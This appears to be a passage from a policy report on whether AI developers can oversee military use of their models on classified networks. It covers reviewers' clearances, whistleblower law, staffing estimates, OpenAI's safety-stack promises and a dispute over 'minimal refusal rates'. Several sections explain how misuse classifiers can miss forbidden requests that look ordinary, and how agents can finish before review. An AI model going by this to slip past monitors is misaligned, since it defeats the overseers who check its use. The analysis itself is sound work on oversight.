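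The reviewer's independence matters because a pause could be expensive for her employer. A sales manager hoping to renew an agreement like Anthropic's, with its $200 million ceiling, would not want her to keep interrupting the customer's work. That manager should therefore not set her pay, choose her cases or be able to overrule her. She could instead report to a committee of the developer's board, provided its members had clearances.

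A supervisor who is independent within the company would still depend on the government. As the customer, the government can sponsor the company's clearance, its officials decide what she needs to know, and they may control the room where she works. If they found her difficult, they might not need to dismiss her, because they could decide that her task no longer required certain logs.

### Reporting what the reviewer has seen

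Suppose the reviewer finds that the names belong to Americans who attended a protest. If that finding is classified, she may tell the lawyer who wrote the usage policy, or the executive who could suspend the contract, only if that person has the right clearance and a need to know. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, warns its staff about passing such information to anyone else.

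The developer cannot release her from this duty, because her non-disclosure agreement is with the US government. She would still be bound by it if she resigned. DCMA, the Pentagon's contract management agency, reminds government staff that the obligation continues after they leave, and contractors' employees sign an agreement with the same effect.

At least one senior manager at the company will have a clearance, but other directors and executives may not. The government can allow a company to formally exclude some of its leaders from classified information. The cleared manager might then have to ask the board to give up a large contract for reasons he could not explain. The board would have to trust him or do nothing. Secrecy would also prevent the developer's engineers from using the classified request as an example when they trained the next model.

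A developer could reduce the problem by agreeing on an unclassified message in advance, such as "a review under clause 4 has been open for ten days". The board would then know that something was wrong without learning about the operation. Security officials would have to approve the wording, and they might object if the timing of a message could expose a mission.

The reviewer could also complain to an inspector general, who investigates misconduct within a government agency and can receive classified complaints. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Classified Complaints* directs people with Secret information to a site on SIPRNet and those with Top Secret information to one on JWICS. People may not mail Top Secret complaints, but a security office can arrange a courier. A reviewer working on the customer's premises might therefore have to file her complaint from a terminal that belongs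 to the command she is complaining about.

Two main laws protect her from retaliation, and which one applies depends on whose contract she was working on. For ordinary Pentagon contracts, Title 10 of the U.S. Code prohibits contractors and subcontractors from dismissing, demoting or otherwise punishing an employee for certain disclosures. The law protects disclosures to a member of Congress, a representative of a congressional committee, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office (Congress's audit agency), a Pentagon contract official, law enforcement, a court, or someone at her own company responsible for dealing with misconduct. She must reasonably believe she has evidence of a violation of law related to the contract, an abuse of authority, gross mismanagement or waste, or a serious danger to public health or safety.

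If her employer punishes her anyway, she has three years to complain to the Pentagon's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The department can order the company to reinstate her with back pay and cover her legal costs. If the department refuses or takes too long, she can sue the company and ask for a jury. No employment agreement can waive these rights. However, the ban on retaliation does not protect a developer's employee if a government official acting within his authority gives the company a binding order to take the action against her.

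The Title 10 protection does not cover disclosures about the intelligence agencies, or anything an employee discovered while working for one. Her protection there comes from the U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*. It covers lawful disclosures to inspectors general, the Director of National Intelligence, the congressional intelligence committees and their members, and certain supervisors, including some at the contractor. It leaves enforcement to the president and does not provide for a jury trial. According to ODNI's *What Are My IC Protections?*, the agency's inspector general first reviews a retaliation complaint. The employee can then request a panel of three other inspectors general, but the intelligence community's inspector general decides whether to convene one. These protections also cover retaliation through a security clearance, which a reviewer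 needs to do her job.

The two laws may leave a gap in coverage because the Title 10 exception covers every element of the intelligence community, while the intelligence law covers only six named agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, and any others the president designates. A reviewer working for a smaller military intelligence unit might fall outside both, although executive directives could still protect her. On a platform that combat units and intelligence agencies share, she might need a lawyer with a security clearance to find out which rules applied to a single log entry.

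Neither law gives general permission to disclose secrets. The Pentagon's acquisition rule, *Whistleblower Protections for Contractor Employees*, states that it creates no new right to disclose classified information. She may be able to take her complaint lawfully to a member of Congress, for instance, but she cannot lawfully take it to an uncleared assistant in the same office. The rule does bar the Pentagon from awarding contracts to companies whose confidentiality agreements stop employees from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse to Pentagon investigators.

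Employees of intelligence contractors can also report an "urgent concern" to Congress through a formal route. The DoD Office of Inspector General defines this to include a serious violation of law or abuse in an intelligence activity, but not a difference of opinion about public policy. Since 2022, inspectors general have had sole authority to determine whether a complaint qualifies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower* (2022), so an agency's leadership cannot decide that it doesn't. The law that created the route does not itself protect the employee from retaliation, so she would have to rely on the other protections.

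These channels are better suited to reporting crimes than to enforcing a developer's policy. If the analyst's office had no legal authority to collect the names, an inspector general would have a clear reason to investigate. But a usage policy may forbid surveillance that the government's lawyers consider lawful. The reviewer could then have solid evidence that the Pentagon had broken the policy but no violation of law to report, and an inspector general might reasonably treat her complaint as a dispute between a supplier and its customer. The laws against retaliation also do not entitle the developer to learn what an inspector general concluded about the use of its model.

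### How many reviewers would a developer need?

Supervision also requires enough staff to review flagged requests. The figures in this example are assumptions. Suppose users on classified networks send a developer's model 200,000 requests a day, and a classifier flags 0.5% of them. At six minutes each, the 1,000 daily reviews would take 100 hours. If each reviewer can spend six hours of a shift on reviews, the developer needs about 17 reviewers on duty each day. If each works five days a week, it needs to employ about 24 to cover all seven days, before allowing for holidays, illness or training.

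A large AI company could afford 24 reviewers, but six minutes is optimistic for a request like the analyst's, where the reviewer has to find out who the people are. The team would also never see the other 199,000 requests, which are likely to include any forbidden request that looks ordinary. Reading a random 1% of these unflagged requests would add 1,990 reviews a day and bring the total to about 70 reviewers.

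Now suppose the requests come from three separate networks, and no reviewer has access to more than one. The first network produces 80% of the flagged requests, the second 15% and the third 5%. If the work could wait for the day shift, the separation would raise the number of people needed only from 24 to 27. If the developer wants at least two reviewers present on every network at all hours, so that it can respond during a night operation, it would need 38. On the third network, six people a day would then share 50 reviews, or about 50 minutes of work each, and they could not use their spare time to help colleagues on the first.

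AI agents would change the numbers much more. One instruction to "keep this list up to date" might lead an agent to search databases, compare records and send itself dozens of further requests. If agents raised the total to two million requests a day and the classifier flagged the same share, the developer would need about 234 reviewers.

A developer could reduce the number of reviewers it needs by reviewing whole tasks instead of single requests. If an average task contained 50 requests, two million requests a day would amount to 40,000 tasks. A classifier that flagged 0.5% of those tasks would produce 200 cases a day. Even if each case took an hour to review, 48 reviewers could handle them, and they would see how the steps in each task fitted together.

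| Assumed case | Reviews a day | Hours | Reviewers on duty each day | Reviewers on the payroll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One team for all networks | 1,000 | 100 | 17 | 24 |
| One team, which also reads 1% of unflagged requests | 2,990 | 299 | 50 | 70 |
| Three separate networks, two reviewers present at all hours | 1,000 | 100 | 26 | 38 |
| Agents send ten times as many requests | 10,000 | 1,000 | 167 | 234 |
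| The same agents, reviewed by task | 200 | 200 | 34 | 48 |

Even if staff reviewed by task, an agent could finish its work before a reviewer opened the case, so she would usually be investigating something that had already happened. To stop a forbidden task in time, the software would have to hold it automatically until she had looked at it. The Pentagon would then have to accept delays caused by false alarms, and 200 tasks a day would be waiting for a contractor's employee to review them.

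A developer would also struggle to expand its team as quickly as agents could multiply requests. A unit might switch on a new group of agents in an afternoon, but a new reviewer without a clearance would need about eight months to get one at Top Secret level, based on the 2026 average. The rule against keeping a cache of cleared employees would make it hard to start the clearance process early.

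## Do OpenAI's cleared staff oversee the Pentagon's use of its models?

OpenAI has made the most explicit public promise of any AI developer that its own staff would help supervise military use. In February 2026 it announced that cleared engineers and safety researchers would work on its classified deployment, and that it could itself check whether the Pentagon respected its red lines. Neither the company nor the government has shown that these staff can read an analyst's request or stop it. OpenAI has since written that it does not oversee the government and should not.

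### What OpenAI announced

In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), posted on 28 February and expanded on 2 March, OpenAI promised to send cleared forward-deployed engineers, who work at the customer's site, to help the government. Cleared safety and alignment researchers, who study how to keep a model's behaviour within intended limits, would be "in the loop". The company would run its own safety stack, the technical safeguards around the model, and keep "full discretion" over it. OpenAI expected this arrangement to let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines, partly by running and updating classifiers. It could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

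On paper, this is much more oversight than Anthropic had with Claude Gov, where the company could not even read the monitor's risk scores. OpenAI itself claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work. It said other developers had loosened their models' safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. It also asked the government to offer the same terms to every AI company.

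But "in the loop" could mean several things. In discussions of weapons, a person in the loop usually approves an action before the system takes it. A safety researcher with that role would have to clear requests, or at least decide what to do about alerts. OpenAI may have meant only that its engineers could consult the researchers. The only task it named for the researchers was to "help improve systems over time", which is product development. Elsewhere in the post, it described its personnel as "additional assurance" against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which does suggest some checking. Smith (2026), in *OpenAI Reaches Classified AI Deployment Deal With DOW*, interpreted it that way, reporting that the staff would help ensure compliance with the safeguards.

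Part of the safety stack may not have existed when OpenAI announced it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026), the company intended to enforce its red lines partly through technical systems it still planned to build. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later admitted the company had rushed the deal.

OpenAI gave few details when reporters asked. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not explained what its safety stack was, or how its experts could oversee a department with more than 2 million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff. A spokesperson replied with links to Altman's earlier statements. Katrina Mulligan, who leads the company's national security work, promised a fuller explanation of the terms, then told a user on X that she was not "obligated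 to share contract language". Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, said only releasing the contract could clear things up.

Some of these critics have interests of their own. The Intercept has been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2024, and another of its sources, the former Army official Brad Carson, co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. Their complaint about the missing details still holds, because anyone can confirm it by reading the post.

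### Could the staff see, judge and stop a forbidden request?

Suppose the analyst with the list of names and phone numbers now uses an OpenAI model, and the people on the list are Americans who attended a protest.

A forward-deployed engineer might be the first OpenAI employee to notice a breach. If the analyst's unit asked her to make the system handle longer lists, she could see some of the names on the screen, and after a few months at the base she might know why the unit wanted them. She would then understand the request better than a reviewer in a distant office could. But OpenAI described her job as helping the government, and did not say that she had to check what she saw against the red lines or report a breach. If she asked whose names they were, the unit could fairly reply that this was outside her job.

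A safety researcher would probably depend on the classifiers, so it matters what OpenAI meant by "running" them. Its cleared staff might watch the results and open any exchange that a classifier flagged. Or OpenAI might install and update the classifiers and decide what they look for, while the Pentagon kept the alerts and the underlying requests. The classifiers could then still stop some forbidden requests automatically, but nobody at OpenAI would know how often that happened or whether the analyst had found a way around them.

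Even full access to the alerts would not justify the claim that OpenAI can verify that no one crosses its red lines, because a forbidden request can look as ordinary as the analyst's. If a classifier had an independent 5% chance of catching each forbidden request, an analyst could make ten of them with a 60% chance of setting off no alert. If OpenAI's staff saw no alerts for a month, they could not tell whether the Pentagon had kept its word or the classifier had missed every forbidden request. They would have to investigate some unflagged requests too, and OpenAI has not said that they can.

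The judgment would also be difficult. The contract language that OpenAI published prohibits intentional surveillance of Americans, so a researcher would need to know both who was on the list and what the analyst was trying to do.

OpenAI's power to act is clearer, but it's poorly suited to dealing with a single request. The only response to a breach that OpenAI described was ending the whole contract. Control of the safety stack might let it respond more narrowly, for example by tightening a classifier so that similar requests fail in future. OpenAI has not said whether its classifier updates must first pass government tests, as new versions of Claude must.

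### What the contract papers show

In September 2026, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that the outlet had obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The documents cover the agreements that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed in July 2025, and later changes to those agreements.

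OpenAI's amendment of 27 February, the day before its public post, confirms the promise of embedded engineers. They help government employees install and use the system, and they may work in "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or a particular field. They could therefore be much closer to military operations than a reader of the post might have guessed. Working there would help them see how soldiers use the model, but the tasks in the amendment are support work. The Intercept quoted no clause about safety researchers, though the redacted text may mention them.

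The amendment also has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government released none of its text, so the heading doesn't show who does the overseeing. The section might set out OpenAI's right to read logs and investigate alerts. It could equally require officers to supervise the model, or give the job to government auditors. There could be good reasons to keep any of this secret, since publishing what the classifiers look for would help users avoid them.

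None of the released Google or xAI papers contain such a section. But OpenAI's was the only classified-network contract the government had released, and The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalents, so the papers don't show whether OpenAI won a safeguard its rivals lack.

All four July 2025 agreements allow the Pentagon to give the developers "appropriate briefings on DoD operational missions and threats", as well as test data based on military tasks. In return, the companies advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, run exercises with it and forecast the risks of future models. A safety researcher who had attended such briefings would be better at guessing what an analyst's request was for. But the briefings are meant to guide the development of the technology, and she would not learn from a general account of the Pentagon's missions what a particular unit did with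 the model last week.

Close cooperation may also make staff less willing to object. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, said the terms have engineers "working in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, saw a conflict of interest when companies report the risks of their own products. She was talking about the risk forecasts, but a developer that oversees its own customer has a similar conflict.

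Outsiders have few other records to consult because the Pentagon often buys AI through "other transaction agreements", which fall outside the normal procurement rules and do not have to appear on the government's main spending website. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, found a $3.5 million contract for "AI platform training" at the military's cyberwarfare command that had drawn almost no public attention. The contract had paid OpenAI more than the $2 million that the Pentagon had by then committed under the much better known July 2025 agreement. The phrase "AI platform training" suggests that the work is teaching people to use the product, so not every OpenAI employee inside a command should be counted as a supervisor.

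### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

Trained refusals matter most on networks where the developer's staff can see little. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes an updated contract, numbered P00003, under which OpenAI would test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". The contract defines these as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that the company agreed to an expanded P00003 that day. The Intercept had asked for final contracts only, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft.

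OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the document appears to be an early draft from the Pentagon. He said that OpenAI rejected the phrase, that the department agreed to remove it, and that the signed contract does not include it.

The government's account changed several times. The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon in the lawsuit first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer asked the outlet to disregard that confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to the Pentagon's technology chief, suggested that the document might be a draft, but he did not know exactly what it was or why officials had released it. He promised a full explanation and then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the correct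 one would follow, but did not say when. Another Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said that the phrase was not in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

By early December 2026, neither side appears to have published the corrected contract. A mix-up is plausible, since a draft and a final text can carry the same number, and the 6 February signatures don't show which text the parties signed. But the released papers contain no version without the phrase, so only the two parties' own statements support the denial. Bliss's statement also leaves open what earlier contracts contained. The 27 February amendment has a section with the same heading about Mission Models, but the government redacted the whole section.

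Even by OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon is asking for a model that rarely refuses. Khlaaf thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". That may go too far, because separate classifiers could still block requests if the model itself refused less often. The Pentagon also has a legitimate complaint about mistaken refusals, such as those the CDC encountered in 2025. But a target for refusals in general penalizes correct refusals as much as mistaken ones. If OpenAI's model declined to map the protesters' contacts, a tester measuring the refusal rate would record a failure.

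### What OpenAI has said since the announcement

On 3 March 2026, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the Pentagon would listen to the company's technical expertise but did not want its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea, according to an unnamed source in NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. "You do not get to make operational decisions," he said. A source quoted in WHEE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’* recalled him adding that employees might approve of the strikes on Iran and disapprove of the operation in Venezuela, but "you don't get to weigh in on that."

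Altman told staff at that meeting that the Pentagon would let OpenAI build its safeguards as it saw fit, while Defense Secretary Hegseth kept final control of operations, according to Business Today's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026), which relies on CNBC's account of a transcript. He hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected a competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

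His distinction works well enough for a request that is forbidden whatever its purpose, but it doesn't work for the analyst's list. A researcher would have to ask who the people were and why the unit wanted them. An officer could see those questions as a contractor commenting on an operation, much as Pentagon officials reacted when Anthropic asked Palantir about the Maduro raid.

In July OpenAI published principles for its national security work, after consulting its staff and an outside expert, David Kris. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) extends them to its existing Pentagon contract. In the principles, OpenAI wrote that it "is not the right institution to oversee government use of AI" and that its visibility in highly sensitive settings "may appropriately be limited". It said it would not deploy powerful AI where no appropriate actor could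 oversee its use, but it assigned that oversight to government officials. Audit logs and misuse classifiers could supplement the officials' oversight where the risk justified it. OpenAI also reserved the right to narrow, suspend or end a partnership, which gives it more options than the termination it described in February. But it tied that right to "sustained or systemic misalignment", so a single list of protesters might not be enough to invoke it.

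In August, OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) went further, stating that the company "does not perform an oversight role over the government, nor should it". It leaves that role to elected officials and public institutions. OpenAI offered these institutions $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products. It also plans to test tools that would let official reviewers examine the requests, answers and software actions behind a government decision. A supervisor of the analyst would need this evidence, but under the plan the institutions would keep it and only authorised government officials could see it.

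These statements do not strictly contradict the February promise. OpenAI could leave the supervision of government to public bodies and still check whether a customer was honouring its contract, as any supplier may. But the check it promised in February would amount to oversight if its staff could also stop a forbidden use. The company has not withdrawn its promise to "independently verify" its red lines, or explained how that promise fits with the limited visibility it accepted in July. In late November, Broadband Breakfast still cited the July post for the company's position and added no new detail about the contract. The article was about Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security strategic initiatives and was previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense. Her background should help the company understand its customer, but it is little evidence of whether anyone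 there could confront that customer.

### Oversight or technical support?

A defender of the arrangement could argue that it gives OpenAI a combination of skills and controls that no other developer has publicly claimed to have on a classified network. The engineers learn what a unit is doing, the researchers know how the model fails, and the company controls classifiers that can block a request before anyone reads it. Because the engineers and researchers hold clearances, an engineer could lawfully describe a worrying case to a researcher who had a need to know. The redacted section may give them the right to investigate it. On this view, OpenAI says little about the details because they are secret, and its modest language since March is a sensible way to exercise influence without provoking the Pentagon.

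The case that the staff's work is technical support depends less on what the redactions might hide. Every staff task that OpenAI or the released contract describes in any detail involves installing the system, helping people use it or improving it. Altman told employees that operational decisions were not theirs to make, and the company has twice denied that it oversees the government. It has not publicly identified anyone who is allowed to read a suspicious request or pause an account. An engineer's warning might also go no further than the command she works for. A former Pentagon AI official interviewed by The Intercept doubted that even a one-star general could report abuse of the system without Hegseth reassigning them.

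The public evidence better supports the second case, at least for the staff. The classifiers may well be a real safeguard, and OpenAI seems to have more control over them than Anthropic had over its monitor. But a safeguard that OpenAI tunes without seeing the results is closer to a product feature than to supervision. Four missing facts would largely settle the question.

| What is unknown | What OpenAI or the contract papers disclose | What would amount to oversight |
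|---|---|---|
| How many people take part | Engineers and safety researchers, with no numbers | Enough cleared reviewers to examine the alerts on every network |
| Which logs they can read | OpenAI runs and updates classifiers | Access to flagged requests, the answers and the documents behind them, plus a sample of unflagged ones |
| What they can halt | OpenAI controls its safety stack and can end the contract | A named person who can pause one request or one account |
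| To whom they report | Nothing | Somebody outside both the sales team and the military unit, with a duty to respond |

OpenAI could probably fill in parts of this table without revealing a secret. An adversary would learn very little about any mission from the number of reviewers or the job title of the person who receives their reports. The company would presumably need the Pentagon's consent to publish these details.

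## Why do governments and developers seldom agree to such supervision?

A government can accept a written limit more easily than it can accept checks on whether it complies. The Pentagon used Claude under Anthropic's restrictions for about two years, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that officials did not treat the restrictions as a security risk during that time. By early 2026 the department wanted Anthropic to drop them. But it was Anthropic's question about whether US forces had used Claude in the Maduro raid that alarmed its leaders, according to Emil Michael's account in Ma's *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (2026).

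Developers also have reasons to leave supervision to others. It would cost them money and could make them answerable for what they saw, and a competitor could win the contract by not asking to supervise.

### The Pentagon's objections

Michael's main argument starts from the premise that elected officials should decide how the country uses force and surveillance, and that they do so through laws and regulations. A supplier that adds its own rule restricts those officials without voters' approval. Michael concludes that a supplier should accept every lawful use, and he called the alternative "not democratic" in an interview for DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’*. Minevich (2026), in *Anthropic just sued the Pentagon*, put it more bluntly: "we don't let Lockheed dictate targeting doctrine."

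This argument is strong against a company that gives orders to officers, but weaker against one that declines to sell its product for certain purposes, because the government can buy from somebody else. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reports that Judge Lin made this point in March 2026, writing that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". Dario Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. But her point holds only if another supplier exists, and until shortly before her order, Claude had been the only model on classified networks. If every leading developer imposed the same limit, their policies would restrict the government almost as a law does.

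Anthropic also argued that a limit agreed in advance differs from a veto over single operations. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the company's two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas" and that operational decisions belonged to the military. Under such a limit, an officer knows the rule before planning begins and does not need anyone's approval, and the government has consented to the rule by signing the contract. Defense Secretary Hegseth rejected the distinction and accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

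Amodei's distinction is sound for a written rule but harder to apply to supervision. Someone has to decide whether the analyst's list of names and phone numbers falls under the ban on mass surveillance. If a developer's employee decides, she is judging a particular operation, and if she can also pause the request, she has a temporary veto. A government could therefore consistently accept the limit but refuse the supervisor. It might even refuse a supervisor who could only read logs, since her employer could use what she learned to decide whether to end the contract.

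This position leaves the Pentagon to judge its own compliance. Michael's answer was "You have to trust your military to do the right thing", according to CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*. A better answer would have been that inspectors general and congressional committees already check the military and have a public mandate to do so. But they have no duty to enforce a developer's policy.

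Secrecy gives the government another reason to refuse. Every additional person who can read the requests could leak them, and the mission can go ahead without a reviewer. In the Anthropic dispute, this motive is mostly inferred. In the passages of his memo that the California court quoted, Michael complains about the company's terms, its questions and its statements to the press, but does not accuse it of leaking classified information. Still, he believed Anthropic was using private negotiations for its own publicity, and an official who believed that would be unlikely to want the company's staff to read operational logs.

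However, contractors' employees already handle secrets, including the cleared engineers OpenAI has promised. Secrecy can justify choosing reviewers carefully and keeping their number small, but it does not explain why an engineer may see a screen that a reviewer may not, since a contract could give both a need to know.

One argument against such supervision is that some military decisions leave no time to consult a supplier. Michael's example is a hypersonic missile that the military has 90 seconds to shoot down. He told Pirate Wires, a technology news site, that Anthropic's leaders had been willing to consider an exception for this case but wanted him to call them each time he needed one. Anthropic called this "patently false". Michael said that 20 people in the room could confirm his account.

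If Michael's account is accurate, the arrangement was unworkable, but the two sides could have written an exception for missile defence into the contract so that nobody had to call. Michael replies that he had to imagine every future wartime scenario that might need an exception, which no negotiator can do. A clause that let an officer proceed in an emergency and explain afterwards would cover most of the cases he missed.

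Reading logs the next day would not slow anybody down either, so the objection about speed applies only to advance approval in urgent operations. Many military uses are less urgent than Michael's example. An analyst mapping the contacts of several hundred people, for instance, can usually wait a few minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the Iran campaign, said that AI tools sifted data in seconds but humans made the final decisions on what to shoot, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Microsoft and retired military chiefs back AI company Anthropic in court fight*.

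The Pentagon's fear of depending on one supplier is harder to dismiss. A unit may build its work around that supplier's model and then have no replacement if the supplier objects to an operation or the model refuses a task. Michael said the question about the raid made him imagine a guardrail or refusal leaving American forces at risk in the next raid. SecurityWeek reported that he wanted a partner who would not "wig out in the middle".

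The armed forces already knew this problem from conventional weapons. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* cites a 2006 Government Accountability Office report on systems such as the C-17 and F-22 aircraft. The Army and the Air Force had not obtained all the rights they needed to the manufacturers' technical data, which limited their options for maintaining the equipment.

Anthropic could not switch off a copy of Claude once it was delivered, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use the Pentagon had asked about. There was a real possibility that Claude's training would make it refuse a request at a bad moment. But the Pentagon could reduce that risk by testing the model more thoroughly and keeping a second model ready, and it could do both while still letting reviewers see the logs.

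Michael wanted to give several suppliers "all the same exact terms". With several suppliers, the Pentagon has less to fear from any one of them, so it could more safely let a developer supervise. But it also has less reason to agree to supervision, because it can turn to the others. If the terms are identical, no developer can offer closer supervision than its rivals.

Another difficulty is that the more a developer's on-site engineers help a unit, the more the unit depends on that developer. Michael said that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the department, while its competitors had been less aggressive about providing forward-deployed engineers.

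### Why developers rarely insist

Developers say publicly that supervising the military is not their job. Amodei wrote that no private company should take part in operational decisions, and OpenAI has denied that it oversees the government at all. These statements do not establish the companies' motives, because both had good reason to reassure the Pentagon whatever they believed. Amodei was preparing to challenge a security designation in court when he wrote, and OpenAI had a contract to protect.

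Commercial pressure makes it harder for developers to insist on supervision. OpenAI announced its own agreement hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed and seemed to accept terms that Anthropic had rejected (Fortune, 2026). The day before the deadline, employees of OpenAI and Google had warned in an open letter that the Pentagon was "trying to divide each company" (Fortune, 2026). If all the leading developers insisted on a right to review, the Pentagon would have no leading alternative. But any one of them could gain by dropping the demand while the others kept it, and a joint refusal might raise antitrust problems.

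A developer that holds out may lose more than the contract. Anthropic estimated that the measures against it, if they took full effect, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100% and cost it several billion dollars in 2026. The company had reason to give the court a high figure, but the government did not rebut it. Other developers could reasonably conclude that arguing with the Pentagon is dangerous, even over a modest right to see logs.

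Many developers would also need an integrator's cooperation. Anthropic's usage policy for the military bound its platform partners, and one of them, Palantir, dealt with the users. When Anthropic asked about the raid, both Palantir and the Pentagon interpreted the question as a possible threat to their access, Ma reports. An integrator in that position has an obvious reason to tell the developer as little as possible, although this is an inference about its motives. It can also replace the developer. After the government's ban, one Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. That partner switched under pressure from the ban, but an integrator could also switch because it found a developer's questions inconvenient.

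Some staff do not want their company to do military work at all. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics engineering at OpenAI, resigned in March 2026. She accepted that AI has a role in national security, but thought that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation. It is unclear whether objections like hers make executives more or less willing to supervise military use. Some employees might stay only if somebody checked how the military used their work. Others can accept building a general model but would refuse to review requests about air strikes every day, and executives who want to avoid more resignations might prefer not to ask them.

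Supervision could also create legal risk for a developer by giving it knowledge of how its model is used. The Center for Constitutional Rights, an advocacy group, argued in a court brief that the military's use of Claude exposes Anthropic and its officers to prosecution in the United States and abroad. It alleges that the Pentagon used the model in war crimes, which no court has established. Under many legal systems, a person who helps with a crime is guilty only if they knew enough about it. A developer that cannot see the requests can say it did not know, but that defence is much weaker once its reviewer has read about a planned attack and let it proceed. No developer has publicly given this as a reason to avoid oversight, and deliberate ignorance is a poor defence because courts may treat it as knowledge. Still, a cautious company lawyer might advise against collecting evidence that the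 company has no power to act on.

Cost is another inferred motive. Suppose each of the 24 reviewers in the earlier staffing example costs $250,000 a year, including the secure workplace. The team would cost $6 million a year, three times what the Pentagon had committed under OpenAI's $200 million agreement when Poulson examined it. A company with billions in revenue could afford this, but the manager responsible for the contract would have to explain why it lost money. If the developer added the cost to its price, the Pentagon would be paying for a service it does not want.

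### Arms makers' technicians and Project Maven

Arms makers have long sent technicians to work beside troops, installing and repairing equipment and training the people who use it. A commander would be foolish to ignore a technician who finds a crack in an engine and warns that the aircraft is unsafe to fly, but nobody asks technicians whether the next target is lawful.

Arms makers do not write targeting doctrine, but they do warn buyers against unsafe uses, for example by setting a maximum load for an aircraft or a maximum rate of fire for a gun. Minevich's comparison with Lockheed is therefore only half right. Anthropic gave the Pentagon a similar warning as part of its position, saying that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that mistakes could have grave consequences.

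Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told DefenseScoop that the technology fails in unpredictable ways, so a supplier might reasonably ask what the military is trying to do and how to help it do that safely. She hoped Anthropic had asked about the Maduro raid in that spirit. She thought objections would make sense if Anthropic had instead insisted that the Pentagon follow the company's rules.

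Anthropic's limit on surveillance is harder to defend as a product warning because it rests partly on a judgment about the law. The company warned that Claude might collect more information than a user intended, but it also argued that AI had enabled forms of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". Michael could fairly reply that Congress should make that judgment.

Checking a large language model properly also reveals a great deal about the mission it is used for. A technician can inspect an engine without knowing where the aircraft is going, but an engineer checking whether Claude confuses ambulances with military trucks has to see the images, the answers and preferably what happened next. A government that welcomes an arms maker's technician may therefore still refuse the engineer.

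Google, by contrast, left Project Maven, a contract under which it built software to identify vehicles, buildings and people in drone footage. In 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter (which Trope misdates to 2019) asking the company to cancel the project and promise never to build warfare technology. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The employees replied in the letter that, once the software was delivered, the military could easily use it to help with those tasks.

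The protesters had identified the problem that Anthropic later faced, but they wanted Google to stop the work and did not ask for a right to inspect the military's use. Google completed its Maven contract and did not seek another, though it later did other work for the armed forces, such as detecting corrosion on Navy ships. The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, and Palantir now operates it. Google's departure met at least some of the protesters' demands, but it gave nobody at the company a way to learn what Maven was later used for.

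Google's contract is not public, but Trope suggests two reasons why the company did not just stop work. Standard procurement rules require a contractor to keep working during a dispute with the government. Stopping would also have damaged Google's official performance record, which agencies consult when they award new contracts. If a developer under the same rules discovered a forbidden use, it might have to keep supplying its model during the dispute. Many of the Pentagon's AI agreements fall outside those rules, and in those cases the developer's position would depend on the terms it had negotiated.

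### Starlink

Starlink is the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Ukraine's armed forces have relied on it since the full-scale war began in 2022, and SpaceX has been able to limit how they use it. Private donations and a contract with a US foreign aid agency helped pay for the service, and the Pentagon announced in June 2023 that it was buying Starlink for Ukraine, according to SBS's *'Ignorance and a big ego'* (2023).

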